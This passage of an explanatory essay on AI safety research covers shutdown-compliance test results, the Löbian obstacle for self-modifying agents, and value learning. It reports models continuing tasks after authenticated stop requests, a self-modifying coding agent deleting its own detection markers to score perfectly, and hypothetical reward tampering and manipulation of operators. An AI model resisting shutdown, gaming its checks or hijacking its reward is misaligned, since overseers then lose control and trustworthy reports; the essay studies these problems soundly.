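|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |

These figures are for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks. When the models had no way to check who sent a request, those that most reliably obeyed real requests also tended to obey fake ones. The 2015 model leaves out this difficulty because its agent always knows whether its programmers have pressed the button.

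On the developers' conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so authentication doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. Some models' stated reason was that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi responded to the budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued the next command without announcing a refusal.

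With a signature check, current models usually stop when told to, which is the first of the five requirements. The test provides little evidence about the other four, because the models had no off switch to disable and, on the benchmarks, nothing executed their commands. Schlatter's experiment comes closer to testing whether a model will prevent its own shutdown, but it covers a single artificial task with little at stake.

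Developers have begun to put the requirement in writing. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It ranks human control above capability and task completion, a priority that some models reversed in Biyani and colleagues' tests. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

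## Self-modifying agents: trusting a successor smarter than oneself

A shutdown button protects people only while the system stays as its programmers left it. An agent that rewrites its own code or builds a more capable replacement can lose that protection and every other guarantee about the original program, even by mistake. In discussing this verification problem, Russell and colleagues cite two older works for the idea of machines that repeatedly improve themselves. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine clever enough to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge stressed how hard it would be for people to predict what a smarter-than-human agent will do.

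Russell and colleagues report a difficulty that comes from logic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. They write that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot "in the obvious way" provide assurance about similar systems, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem it would then be inconsistent. They add that it is "not yet clear" whether anyone can overcome this, or whether other verification methods of similar strength have the same problem. They cite a 2013 paper by the mathematician Nik Weaver and a report by MIRI's Fallenstein and Soares, which they date to 2014. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the Fallenstein and Soares report on 15 January, four days after the open letter.

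### An agent that acts only on proofs

The "obvious way" is to build an agent that changes nothing, itself included, without a proof that the change is safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work this out for an agent with two parts. A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation, and "do nothing" will serve. A suggester, which is a clever program that nobody fully trusts, looks for a better action a. Along with a, it has to deliver a formal proof that

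EU(a) ≥ EU(default)

The agent checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a; otherwise, it takes the default. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the agent doesn't need to trust the suggester. As long as the formal system proves only true statements and EU measures the right thing, the agent does at least as well as it would by doing nothing.

Now let a be the action of replacing the agent with a successor that has the same design and a better suggester. Fallenstein and Soares treat this like any other action, so the agent needs a proof that the successor will do at least as well as the default. It can't get this proof by working out what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could do that, the successor would not be smarter. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) credits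 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with naming this the Vingean principle. Soares and Fallenstein write that existing verification techniques could ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war would be a different problem.

The agent therefore has to judge how its successor reasons without predicting what it will conclude. MIRI's researchers call this Vingean reflection. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute. The program can't know what those thoughts will be, but it needs some reason to expect that they will be about winning the game.

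For the proof-checking agent, the general argument would go like this:

1. The successor takes an action only if it has a proof that the action is at least as good as its default. Otherwise it takes the default.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does is at least as good as its default.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The programmers relied on the second line when they judged the original agent safe to run, but the agent can use that line only if it can prove it, and the line is a general claim about a formal system as strong as the agent's own.

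People new to the subject often propose the proof requirement as the solution. In one online exchange, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic of MIRI suggested accepting only modifications that come with a proof of safety. The reply was that MIRI's work starts from this "obvious" strategy. The problem is that the strategy rules out changes that anyone can see are fine, but the critic had assumed MIRI was concerned about safe changes that happen to have no proof.

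### What Gödel and Löb rule out

Let T be a formal system that can do arithmetic. Such a system can describe its own proofs, because one can code proofs as numbers. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the sentence in T's own language that means "T proves φ". If the successor uses the same system T as its parent, the second line of the argument becomes a scheme with one instance for every sentence φ:

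□φ → φ

If φ is 0 = 1, the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T does not prove 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An agent whose system contains the whole scheme is therefore reasoning in an inconsistent system, which can prove every statement.

Löb's theorem sharpens this by covering each sentence separately:

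if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

In words, T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts that Martin Hugo Löb found the theorem while answering the logician Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability, unlike Gödel's sentence, which asserts that it is unprovable.

The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom "φ is false". Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. Adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves φ, so T′ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent, and hence T proves φ.

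If the agent's system contains □φ → φ for every φ, the suggester can find a valid proof that any action beats the default, so the check provides no protection. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent could also prove that its successor's default is the worst possible policy.

The alternative is to leave the scheme out and use a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. The agent is then safe, but it cannot prove the second line of the argument. This limitation, known as the Löbian obstacle, prevents it from approving a successor of its own design, even one that differs only in running on a faster computer.

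*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act once it knows that a certain sentence A is true. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in exactly the same system and reports when it has proved A. When the assistant reports success, the machine knows only that A is *provable*, which does not let it conclude A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

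### Counting down from five

The most direct way round the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger system than its child. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "whatever T₀ proves is true", let T₂ be T₁ plus "whatever T₁ proves is true", and so on. None of these systems asserts its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does no damage. They are all consistent if ZFC together with one standard extra axiom, the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, is consistent. An agent that starts with T₅ then has the following future:

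| Agent | System it uses | Strongest system it can approve in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₅ | T₄ |
| 1st successor | T₄ | T₃ |
| 2nd successor | T₃ | T₂ |
| 3rd successor | T₂ | T₁ |
| 4th successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| 5th successor | T₀ (plain ZFC) | None |

The process ends after five rewrites. The fifth successor may have far better hardware and a far better suggester than the original, and it can still act in the world. But it has no argument of this kind for building another agent that acts on proofs, so it could not approve even an exact copy of itself.

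Fallenstein and Soares start from T₇ and get seven rewrites, which they don't find "particularly satisfactory". Starting from T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million, but a program that rewrote itself once a second would use those up in under twelve days. The limit may apply even to an agent that never changes its code. In their model, deciding to leave the code alone is conceptually the same as deciding to rewrite it, because either way the agent chooses what program will run next.

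The systems' weakness would hardly matter for everyday purposes. T₅ can prove that T₄ is consistent, which T₄ itself can't, but a robot seldom needs to know such things. The main problem is that the chain ends, and the designers have to fix its length before they know how many improvements they will want.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the difficulty is more than a quirk of formal proofs, because an agent that simply trusts its future self can also go wrong. They use an example that Yudkowsky described in 2013. An agent wants a button to get pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code.

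The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting is fine. But it reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

This reasoning applies to any agent that fully trusts its successor's reasoning, whether or not it relies on proofs. The Löbian obstacle is useful here, because an agent that uses plain ZFC cannot justify waiting and so presses the button at once. Any solution to the obstacle has to permit good rewrites without letting the agent postpone the press indefinitely.

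The paradox depends on a goal under which the agent loses nothing by any finite delay but loses everything if it never presses the button. If pressing the button now is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, waiting can bring at most 0.9, so the agent presses immediately. Such discounting removes the failure here, though it has drawbacks, as in the shutdown problem.

### Chains that do not run out

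Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the obstacle in a 2013 draft that grew out of MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes it as about 20,000 words long and "aimed at mathematicians". An agent *tiles* if it will approve the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat forever. According to Weaver, the draft gives two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. He calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

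A result by Fallenstein from the same year is easier to assess. She found an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on that prove only true statements, where each system can prove that the next one is sound. Because the indices increase, the agent never runs out of systems. However, this trust covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, some property holds", where a computer can check each case. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" has this form if the environment is computable. "The button gets pressed at some time" asserts that a suitable time exists, so it lacks this form and the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox does not apply.

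Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of utilities in the required form. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that the reward at step t is multiplied by (½)ᵗ. All the rewards after step 10 are then worth at most (½)¹⁰ in total, or about 0.001. The new plan is at least as good as the default exactly when, for every pair of finite horizons, the new plan's rewards up to the first horizon, plus the most that could come afterwards, are at least the default's rewards up to the second. A computer can check this condition for any given pair if the rewards are computable. An agent that discounts the future in this way can therefore justify an unlimited series of rewrites. This is real mathematical progress, though it still assumes that the agent can prove things about its expected utility.

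Weaver weakens what the agent has to believe. His system has a predicate "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but it has no general rule for inferring φ from "φ is assertible". Without that rule, Löb's theorem is no longer an obstacle, and the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then changes the agent's instructions so that if φ permits an action, "φ is assertible" permits it too. The machine with the assistant can now act on the assistant's report without checking the proof.

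Assertibility also handles a harder case, where a system can prove "for every n, I can prove A(n)" but not "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent system of the usual kind can always prove the second statement when it can prove the first. With assertibility, the first statement implies that the second is assertible, which is enough to act on.

Delegating actions is harder still, because the parent has to approve in advance every judgement its successor might make. One option is to let the successor think but not act, which turns it into the assistant again. Weaver's other option gives each agent a number κ that is one larger than the next agent's. The first agent acts if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over (assertible that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on), and the second agent does the same with κ₂. No ordinary whole numbers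 can satisfy this rule for an endless series of agents. The axioms are still consistent if the base system is, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number".

Weaver's approach is ingenious, but what it guarantees is unclear. He proves that, if the base system is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible to any finite depth. But his agents need a guarantee about goals in the world, at a depth that isn't a definite number, and he assumes that versions of his theorems hold in that case. He doubts that the problem, as currently posed, has a standard solution. Russell and colleagues cite him only for the difficulty, although most of his paper is about ways to resolve it.

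Researchers around MIRI were also dissatisfied with the existing methods. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, reports that these methods solve both test problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but are still "by no means satisfactory". The methods were hard to improve because they had passed the only tests anyone had set, and nobody could say exactly what was wrong with them.

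### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that works with probabilities does not have to prove that its successor's system is sound. If ZFC proves only true statements, it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so an agent can assign "ZFC is consistent" a probability such as 0.999 without contradicting itself. Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but did not show that such agents tile.

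Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász built a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Exact access to those probabilities would cause a contradiction for the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 0.5". If its probability were below 0.5, the sentence would be certainly true and should have probability 1. Otherwise, it would be certainly false and should have probability 0. The logic avoids this contradiction by giving the system access to its probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. The system assigns the sentence 0.5 but cannot determine whether the exact value is slightly above or below that. Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox affects this logic in almost the same way as it affects proof-based agents.

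In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a much more developed theory called logical induction. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as it works out more proofs. The probabilities are like prices in a betting market where a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

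From this condition Garrabrant and colleagues derive a theorem about self-trust. If Pₙ(φ) is the inductor's probability for φ on day n, and m is a later day, then roughly

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

Suppose φ is a claim about a distant digit of π. If the inductor supposes that it will assign φ more than 90% a year from now, it assigns φ at least about 90% today under that supposition. It treats its later self as better informed without knowing what that self will conclude, as Vingean reflection requires. The inductor can do this without being certain that its axioms are consistent, and its probability for their consistency does not converge to 1.

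The guarantee is narrower than the word "self-trust" suggests. The sign ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as n grows but has no useful bound on any particular day. The later self runs the same algorithm, so the theorem does not cover a successor with a new design. The theorem also concerns beliefs about mathematics, whereas a parent has to trust what its successor will do and which goals it will pursue. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *tiling agents*, lists "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" from June 2018, followed two months later by a "preliminary attempt" at probabilistic tiling.

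Positive results for idealised agents that maximise expected utility came later. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. An agent using this theory follows the policy that would have looked best in advance, instead of reconsidering once it knows its situation.

### Keeping goals and decision rules

The companion survey treats trust in a successor as part of the larger question of whether an agent's goals survive its own improvements. At first sight they should, since few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their families. The survey asks whether this holds in general and, if not, whether one can design agents for which it does. It also asks whether humans provide evidence, such as whether children keep their values as they grow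 up, and notes that almost nobody cares about the will of Zeus any more. A further question is whether an agent that balances several ethical systems would build successors that respect all of them. Bostrom's argument for goal preservation explains why an agent would want to keep its goals, but the agent must also be able to tell whether a smarter successor shares them, which requires the kind of trust that Löb's theorem makes difficult. The same applies to passing on shutdown behaviour.

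An agent may also want to change how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, the standard view in work on automated planning, an agent chooses the action that causes the best results. Suppose such an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent cannot influence its copy, so it defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1. If the agent could rewrite itself before being copied, it would choose code that cooperates with copies, and get 2. Causal decision theory is therefore unstable under reflection, meaning that an agent using it would choose to replace it in such cases. The survey raises the question of which decision theory would be stable. Soares and Fallenstein think the answer requires a theory of what would follow if a fixed program did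 something it does not do. They think it also requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, someone can know every part of an elaborate machine and still not know which chute the ball will fall out of, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees all the consequences at once. The agenda mentions both topics in its validity section but does not connect them to self-modification.

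### Systems that do not use proofs

The simplest objection to this work is that real AI systems do not decide what to do by searching for proofs. People don't either, and they still make plans and promises without first proving that their future selves will reason correctly. On this view, the Löbian obstacle applies only to an architecture that nobody will build.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that their model is unrealistic and that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend the model as a starting point for two reasons. First, a successor's source code is a mathematical object, so logic is a natural tool for reasoning about it, and they expect a self-improving system to use something like formal proof whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of that code. Second, they expect similar problems outside formal logic, and cite the probabilistic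 system in which the procrastination paradox arose.

Small risks accumulate over many rewrites, which supports the demand for high confidence in each one. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% risk of a serious error, the chance of getting through a thousand rewrites without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of getting through a billion, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in a hundred billion. No one reaches that level by testing and good judgement. But these figures assume that the errors are independent and that nobody repairs them between rewrites. Doubt about axioms that all generations share, for example, does not grow with the number of rewrites.

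The evidence that the problem carries over is weaker. The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent demands certainty and goes away when it settles for probabilities. The procrastination paradox survives that change, but only for goals that can be delayed without loss. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* notes more generally that Löb's theorem also appears in logics where □ means "the agent knows", provided certain conditions hold. A system that does not use proofs could therefore still have the problem if its beliefs about its own beliefs met those conditions. It is unknown whether any trained system comes close to meeting them. MIRI's formal results are good reason to distrust the argument "it reasons as I do, so it must be right", but they don't establish that future systems will have any trouble rewriting themselves.

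### Rewriting by benchmark score

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed an agent much like the one that Fallenstein and Soares study. His Gödel machine rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle whenever it considers a successor with the same proof system. It has a further difficulty because it keeps its current code by default. It can't rule out that its present system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might happen to find a "proof" for the best possible policy. It therefore can't show that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

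In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does not use proofs. A coding agent driven by a language model edits its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks, stores the versions that still work, and chooses mainly high-scoring ones as parents for the next round. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The language model, which does most of the agent's reasoning, stayed fixed, so the agent improved only its tools and working methods.

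Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, got closer to that. It uses Gemini language models to propose programs and automatic tests to score them. One of its programs sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve thus helped to produce the models it runs on, although people chose the problem and decided whether to use the result.

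Neither system faces the Löbian obstacle, because neither has to prove that everything its successor concludes is true. Each version only has to score well on a test, and its score is evidence only about the kinds of tasks tested. If a new version passes 500 safety tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or up to 6,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate also assumes that later uses resemble the tests, which is doubtful for a successor that can do things its parent could not.

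A score can also reward the wrong thing. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agent from pretending to have run tools. They detected this pretence using markers in the agent's output, and one version got a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers. Requiring a proof would not have helped if the condition to be proved had been "no pretence is detected", because the modified agent met that condition.

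### Cheap machine-checked proofs

Proofs have become much more practical. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) argues that self-modifying programs are worth reconsidering because language models can now propose a change and write its proof. Only a small proof checker, the kernel, needs to be trustworthy. This is Fallenstein and Soares's design with a language model making the suggestions.

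Amin's example is a programming language whose users can change the interpreter, the program that runs their code. Each change needs a proof, checked in the proof language Lean, that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that everything that worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplier, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The kernel rejects a change that would double every numerical result because no proof exists that it preserves the old results.

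This works because it requires proving less than the MIRI agent needed to prove. "Old programs give their old results" is a specific property of one change, and Löb's theorem does not prevent a proof of it. Fast proof checking also makes Weaver's example with the assistant less of a problem, since a machine that can check a long proof in a second loses little by doing so. It doesn't help with a successor that will act on proofs its parent never sees. The parent would then need to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, and more computing power would not remove the obstacle to proving that.

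The system also has to assume that the kernel itself is sound. An engineer could prove that a new kernel accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, which would be a good reason to allow the swap but would not show that either kernel accepts only proofs of true statements. Amin's system lets users change the rules for admitting changes, but only with the approval of a checkpoint one level up, whose own rules are subject to the level above it. This resembles the countdown from T₅, where each system is also justified by the one above it. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

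A fixed kernel that the system cannot modify is probably enough for most engineering purposes, and it is far more practical than any answer available in 2015. What the kernel protects depends on the rule it enforces. Amin's rule compares each change with the language's earlier behaviour, so it treats any original flaw as behaviour to preserve.

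## Value learning: having a system learn what people want

An agent that checks every rewrite of itself against its goals will preserve bad goals as reliably as good ones. In their discussion of validity, Russell and colleagues consider where good goals could come from. They expect people to eventually want agents that act powerfully across many domains, and they doubt that anyone could write down what people prefer in all of them. They therefore recommend research on value learning, in which systems "learn or acquire values at run time".

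### Written rules and reward signals

The agenda's example of a goal too large to write down is a utility function for an entire body of law. In 2015 nobody could produce even a literal version, and Russell and colleagues think one would work badly anyway, because legislators write for people who will apply the law flexibly and who already share its background values. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's well-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. If a utility function subtracts 100 for every vehicle that enters, a robot gatekeeper will turn away an ambulance. A human park keeper would let the ambulance in because he knows what the rule is for, but the robot's programmers have to add an exception for ambulances, then a rule for the ambulance driver who is taking a short cut, and another for pedal cars.

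Much narrower goals have the same problem. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines asking a superintelligent system to find a process that removes cancerous cells from the human body. Soares and Fallenstein list ways it might do this, such as stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects and building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. The person who set the task meant it to be done "without doing anything bad", but a program needs a great deal of cultural knowledge to interpret that condition.

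A system could also understand its makers' intentions very well and still have no motive to act on them. Soares and Fallenstein point out that humans know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

Instead of writing rules, programmers could use reinforcement learning and reward the system when it does well. Russell and colleagues expect this to fail in very capable systems because of an effect similar to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The effect is similar in reinforcement learning because the reward signal is both the measure of how well an agent is doing and the agent's only target.

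An agent can exploit a reward that measures the wrong thing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which the agent never finished the course because it could get a high score by crashing round in circles. The main concern in the agenda, however, is that agents will take control of the reward signal itself. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 point for every minute in which its camera shows a clean floor. Cleaning keeps the floor clean 80% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.8 points a minute. The robot could instead spend ten minutes fixing a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera and earn the full point every minute after that. Over t minutes the photograph earns t − 10 points and cleaning earns 0.8t, so the photograph earns more if the robot plans more than 50 minutes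 ahead. A robot that plans less far ahead, or never thinks of using a photograph, will clean the floor as its owner wants.

Greater ability can therefore make an agent less useful, as Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues also point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI agenda. Soares and Fallenstein think punishing attempts to take over the signal would only teach the agent to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. A value learner has less reason to take over the signal, because if it treats the camera as evidence about the floor, it gains nothing from a photograph it placed in front of the camera itself.

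### Two lines of research

The agenda's few sentences on value learning draw on two bodies of work with different origins. One is Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an actor's goals from its behaviour. Russell (1998) proposed it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) turned the proposal into working methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their aims, which had little to do with superintelligence, were to train machines from expert demonstrations and to find out what natural systems such as foraging animals are maximising.

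The other line began with the question of what a superintelligent agent would do with whatever goal it had. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reward signals were the wrong basis for such an agent and described one that learns its utility function. He co-authored the agenda four years later. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reviews ways to specify goals indirectly, and the report by Soares sets out what a value-learning system would need. MIRI released that report on 29 January 2015, as the last of six describing its research programme.

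Dewey gives a rule for acting on evidence about values but leaves open what that evidence is. Ng and Russell complement this with a way to turn behaviour into evidence, though they say little about how a powerful agent should act on it.

### From behaviour to rewards

Suppose a machine has watched someone long enough to know what they do in every situation, and also knows how each action changes the situation. It wants to find the rewards that would make this behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* states Ng and Russell's answer for a world with finitely many states. The observed behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

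(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, and γ is the discount factor. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the action the person takes, and Pₐ is the same table for the alternative. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the person can expect from there if they keep acting as observed. The condition means that, in every state, the person's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as the alternative does.

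Suppose there are only two rooms, and someone always goes to the kitchen or stays there, though they could always choose the study. The formula then requires only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the study's. Rewards of 10 and 0 fit, and so do 10 and 9.99, or −5 and −6.

A reward of zero in both rooms fits too. If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero whatever the tables contain, so the condition always holds. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms. They deal with it by preferring rewards that separate the person's behaviour from the next best option as clearly as possible, and among those, small rewards that are zero in most states. These are sensible conventions for choosing among the rewards that fit, but the person's behaviour is no evidence for them.

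Realistic problems have too many states to list, so the programmer usually describes each state by a few features, and the machine learns how much weight to give each feature. For a self-driving car, the features might include speed and distance from pedestrians. The programmer then doesn't have to decide exactly how much worse it is to endanger a pedestrian than to miss a stop sign. However, if the programmer leaves out something drivers care about, the machine will have to fit their behaviour using only the features it has.

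The condition also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. In the companion survey, the actor is "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself", while the magazine version of the agenda allows for a "rational or nearly rational actor". Most of the later difficulties arise because the actor may be only nearly rational.

### Acting on uncertain values

Dewey's agent starts with many possible utility functions and a probability for each, which it revises as it observes more. It rates an action by

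value(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Each h is a complete history of what the agent might do and observe if it takes the action. For each history, the agent averages the scores from the candidate utility functions, weighting each function by how well the evidence in that history supports it. It then averages the results across histories, weighting each history by its probability.

Suppose a household robot has to clear a desk and estimates a 10% chance that the owner wants to keep the papers on it.

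| Action | Utility if the owner wants the papers | Utility if the owner wants them gone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the papers | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Throw them away | −100 | 10 | −1 |
| Ask, then do the right thing | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish, but throwing them away by mistake would be so bad that it prefers to ask first, even though nobody programmed it to be cautious or curious.

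The averaging needs a common scale, though. Multiplying every number in the third column by 100 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, since the ratios between the options stay the same. But stacking now averages 451 and throwing away averages 890, so throwing away beats stacking. Evidence about what someone would choose does not determine how to compare one candidate utility function with another, so the designer has to decide.

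An agent of this kind may also try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when this happens. Suppose an operator is about to tell a robot which of two jobs matters, and each answer is equally likely. The robot can score 10 on the easy job and 2 on the hard one, so it expects 6 if it waits. If it accepts whatever answer the operator gives, it can do better by giving up 1 point to persuade the operator to name the easy job, for a total of 9. If it treats a coached answer as no evidence, it remains 50% sure of each goal after the persuasion. Doing the easy job then has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, which is less than 6, so the robot waits. The update rule therefore has to distinguish sincere answers from coached ones. Armstrong's alternative is an "indifferent" agent that has nothing to gain from steering its own learning, much like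 the compensated agent in the shutdown problem.

### Examples, gaps and indirection

Soares considers learning values from labelled examples, the way programs learn to recognise cats. Soares and Fallenstein describe a training set in which many happy humans are labelled "good" and many suffering humans are labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits might be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the system might then build a lot of smiling puppets. This can happen even if every label is correct, because real happiness and the appearance of happiness always occur together in the examples.

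Ordinary classifiers can also learn to use a feature that nobody intended. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a program in his laboratory that was very good at telling apart types of bug on microscope slides. The program relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed between types because someone had prepared the slides for each type on a different day.

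MIRI's proposed remedy is for the system to identify differences its examples don't cover and ask about them. Machine-learning researchers already had methods for choosing informative questions, called active learning, but according to Taylor and colleagues, these mostly assume either very simple candidate rules or a future that resembles the training data. A very capable system's own actions would make the future unlike its training data. The system would also need to know which gaps are worth asking about, since people care whether the puppets are conscious but not about the breeze. Labels defined in terms of the system's current model of the world may also lose their meaning when that model changes.

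Bostrom's indirect approach goes a step further. Because people's preferences rest partly on ignorance and haste, he suggests having the system work out what its operators *would* conclude with more information and more time to think. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the goal is whatever humanity's wishes would converge on under such conditions. The programmers would specify a process for finding the goal without knowing the result. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as still mostly philosophy. It is also hard to test, because nobody could check the system's answer without doing the extra thinking themselves. Russell and colleagues briefly mention such methods, saying they "could become viable" as systems become more capable.

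### Tea, coffee and the size of a preference

To allow for mistakes, researchers usually assume that people choose noisily. The chance that someone picks tea over coffee is then

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much better tea is for them than coffee, and β is their rationality. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose what is better for them. If someone picks tea 73% of the time, β × d must be 1. That leaves many possibilities:

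| Preference for tea (d) | Rationality (β) | Chance of tea | What to serve | Worth a detour costing 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Tea | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | Tea | No |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | Coffee | No, they want coffee |

The first person likes tea a fair amount and chooses rather carelessly, while the second has a weaker preference but chooses more carefully. A waiter who only needs to know what to bring can treat these two alike, but anyone weighing the preference against a drawback needs to tell them apart. The third person wants coffee and is systematically bad at getting what they want. More observations of the same choice would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not show which of the three explanations is right.

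Observing other choices helps up to a point. If the same person picks £2 over £1 73% of the time, and an extra pound is worth 1 to them, then their β is 1 and their preference for tea is as strong as their preference for an extra pound. But this assumes that they want the extra pound. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that if people choose noisily in a known way, observing them in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, is enough to recover their reward function. This removes much of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found, but it does not cover the person in the third row, because it assumes that how people err is already known.

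### Telling values from mistakes

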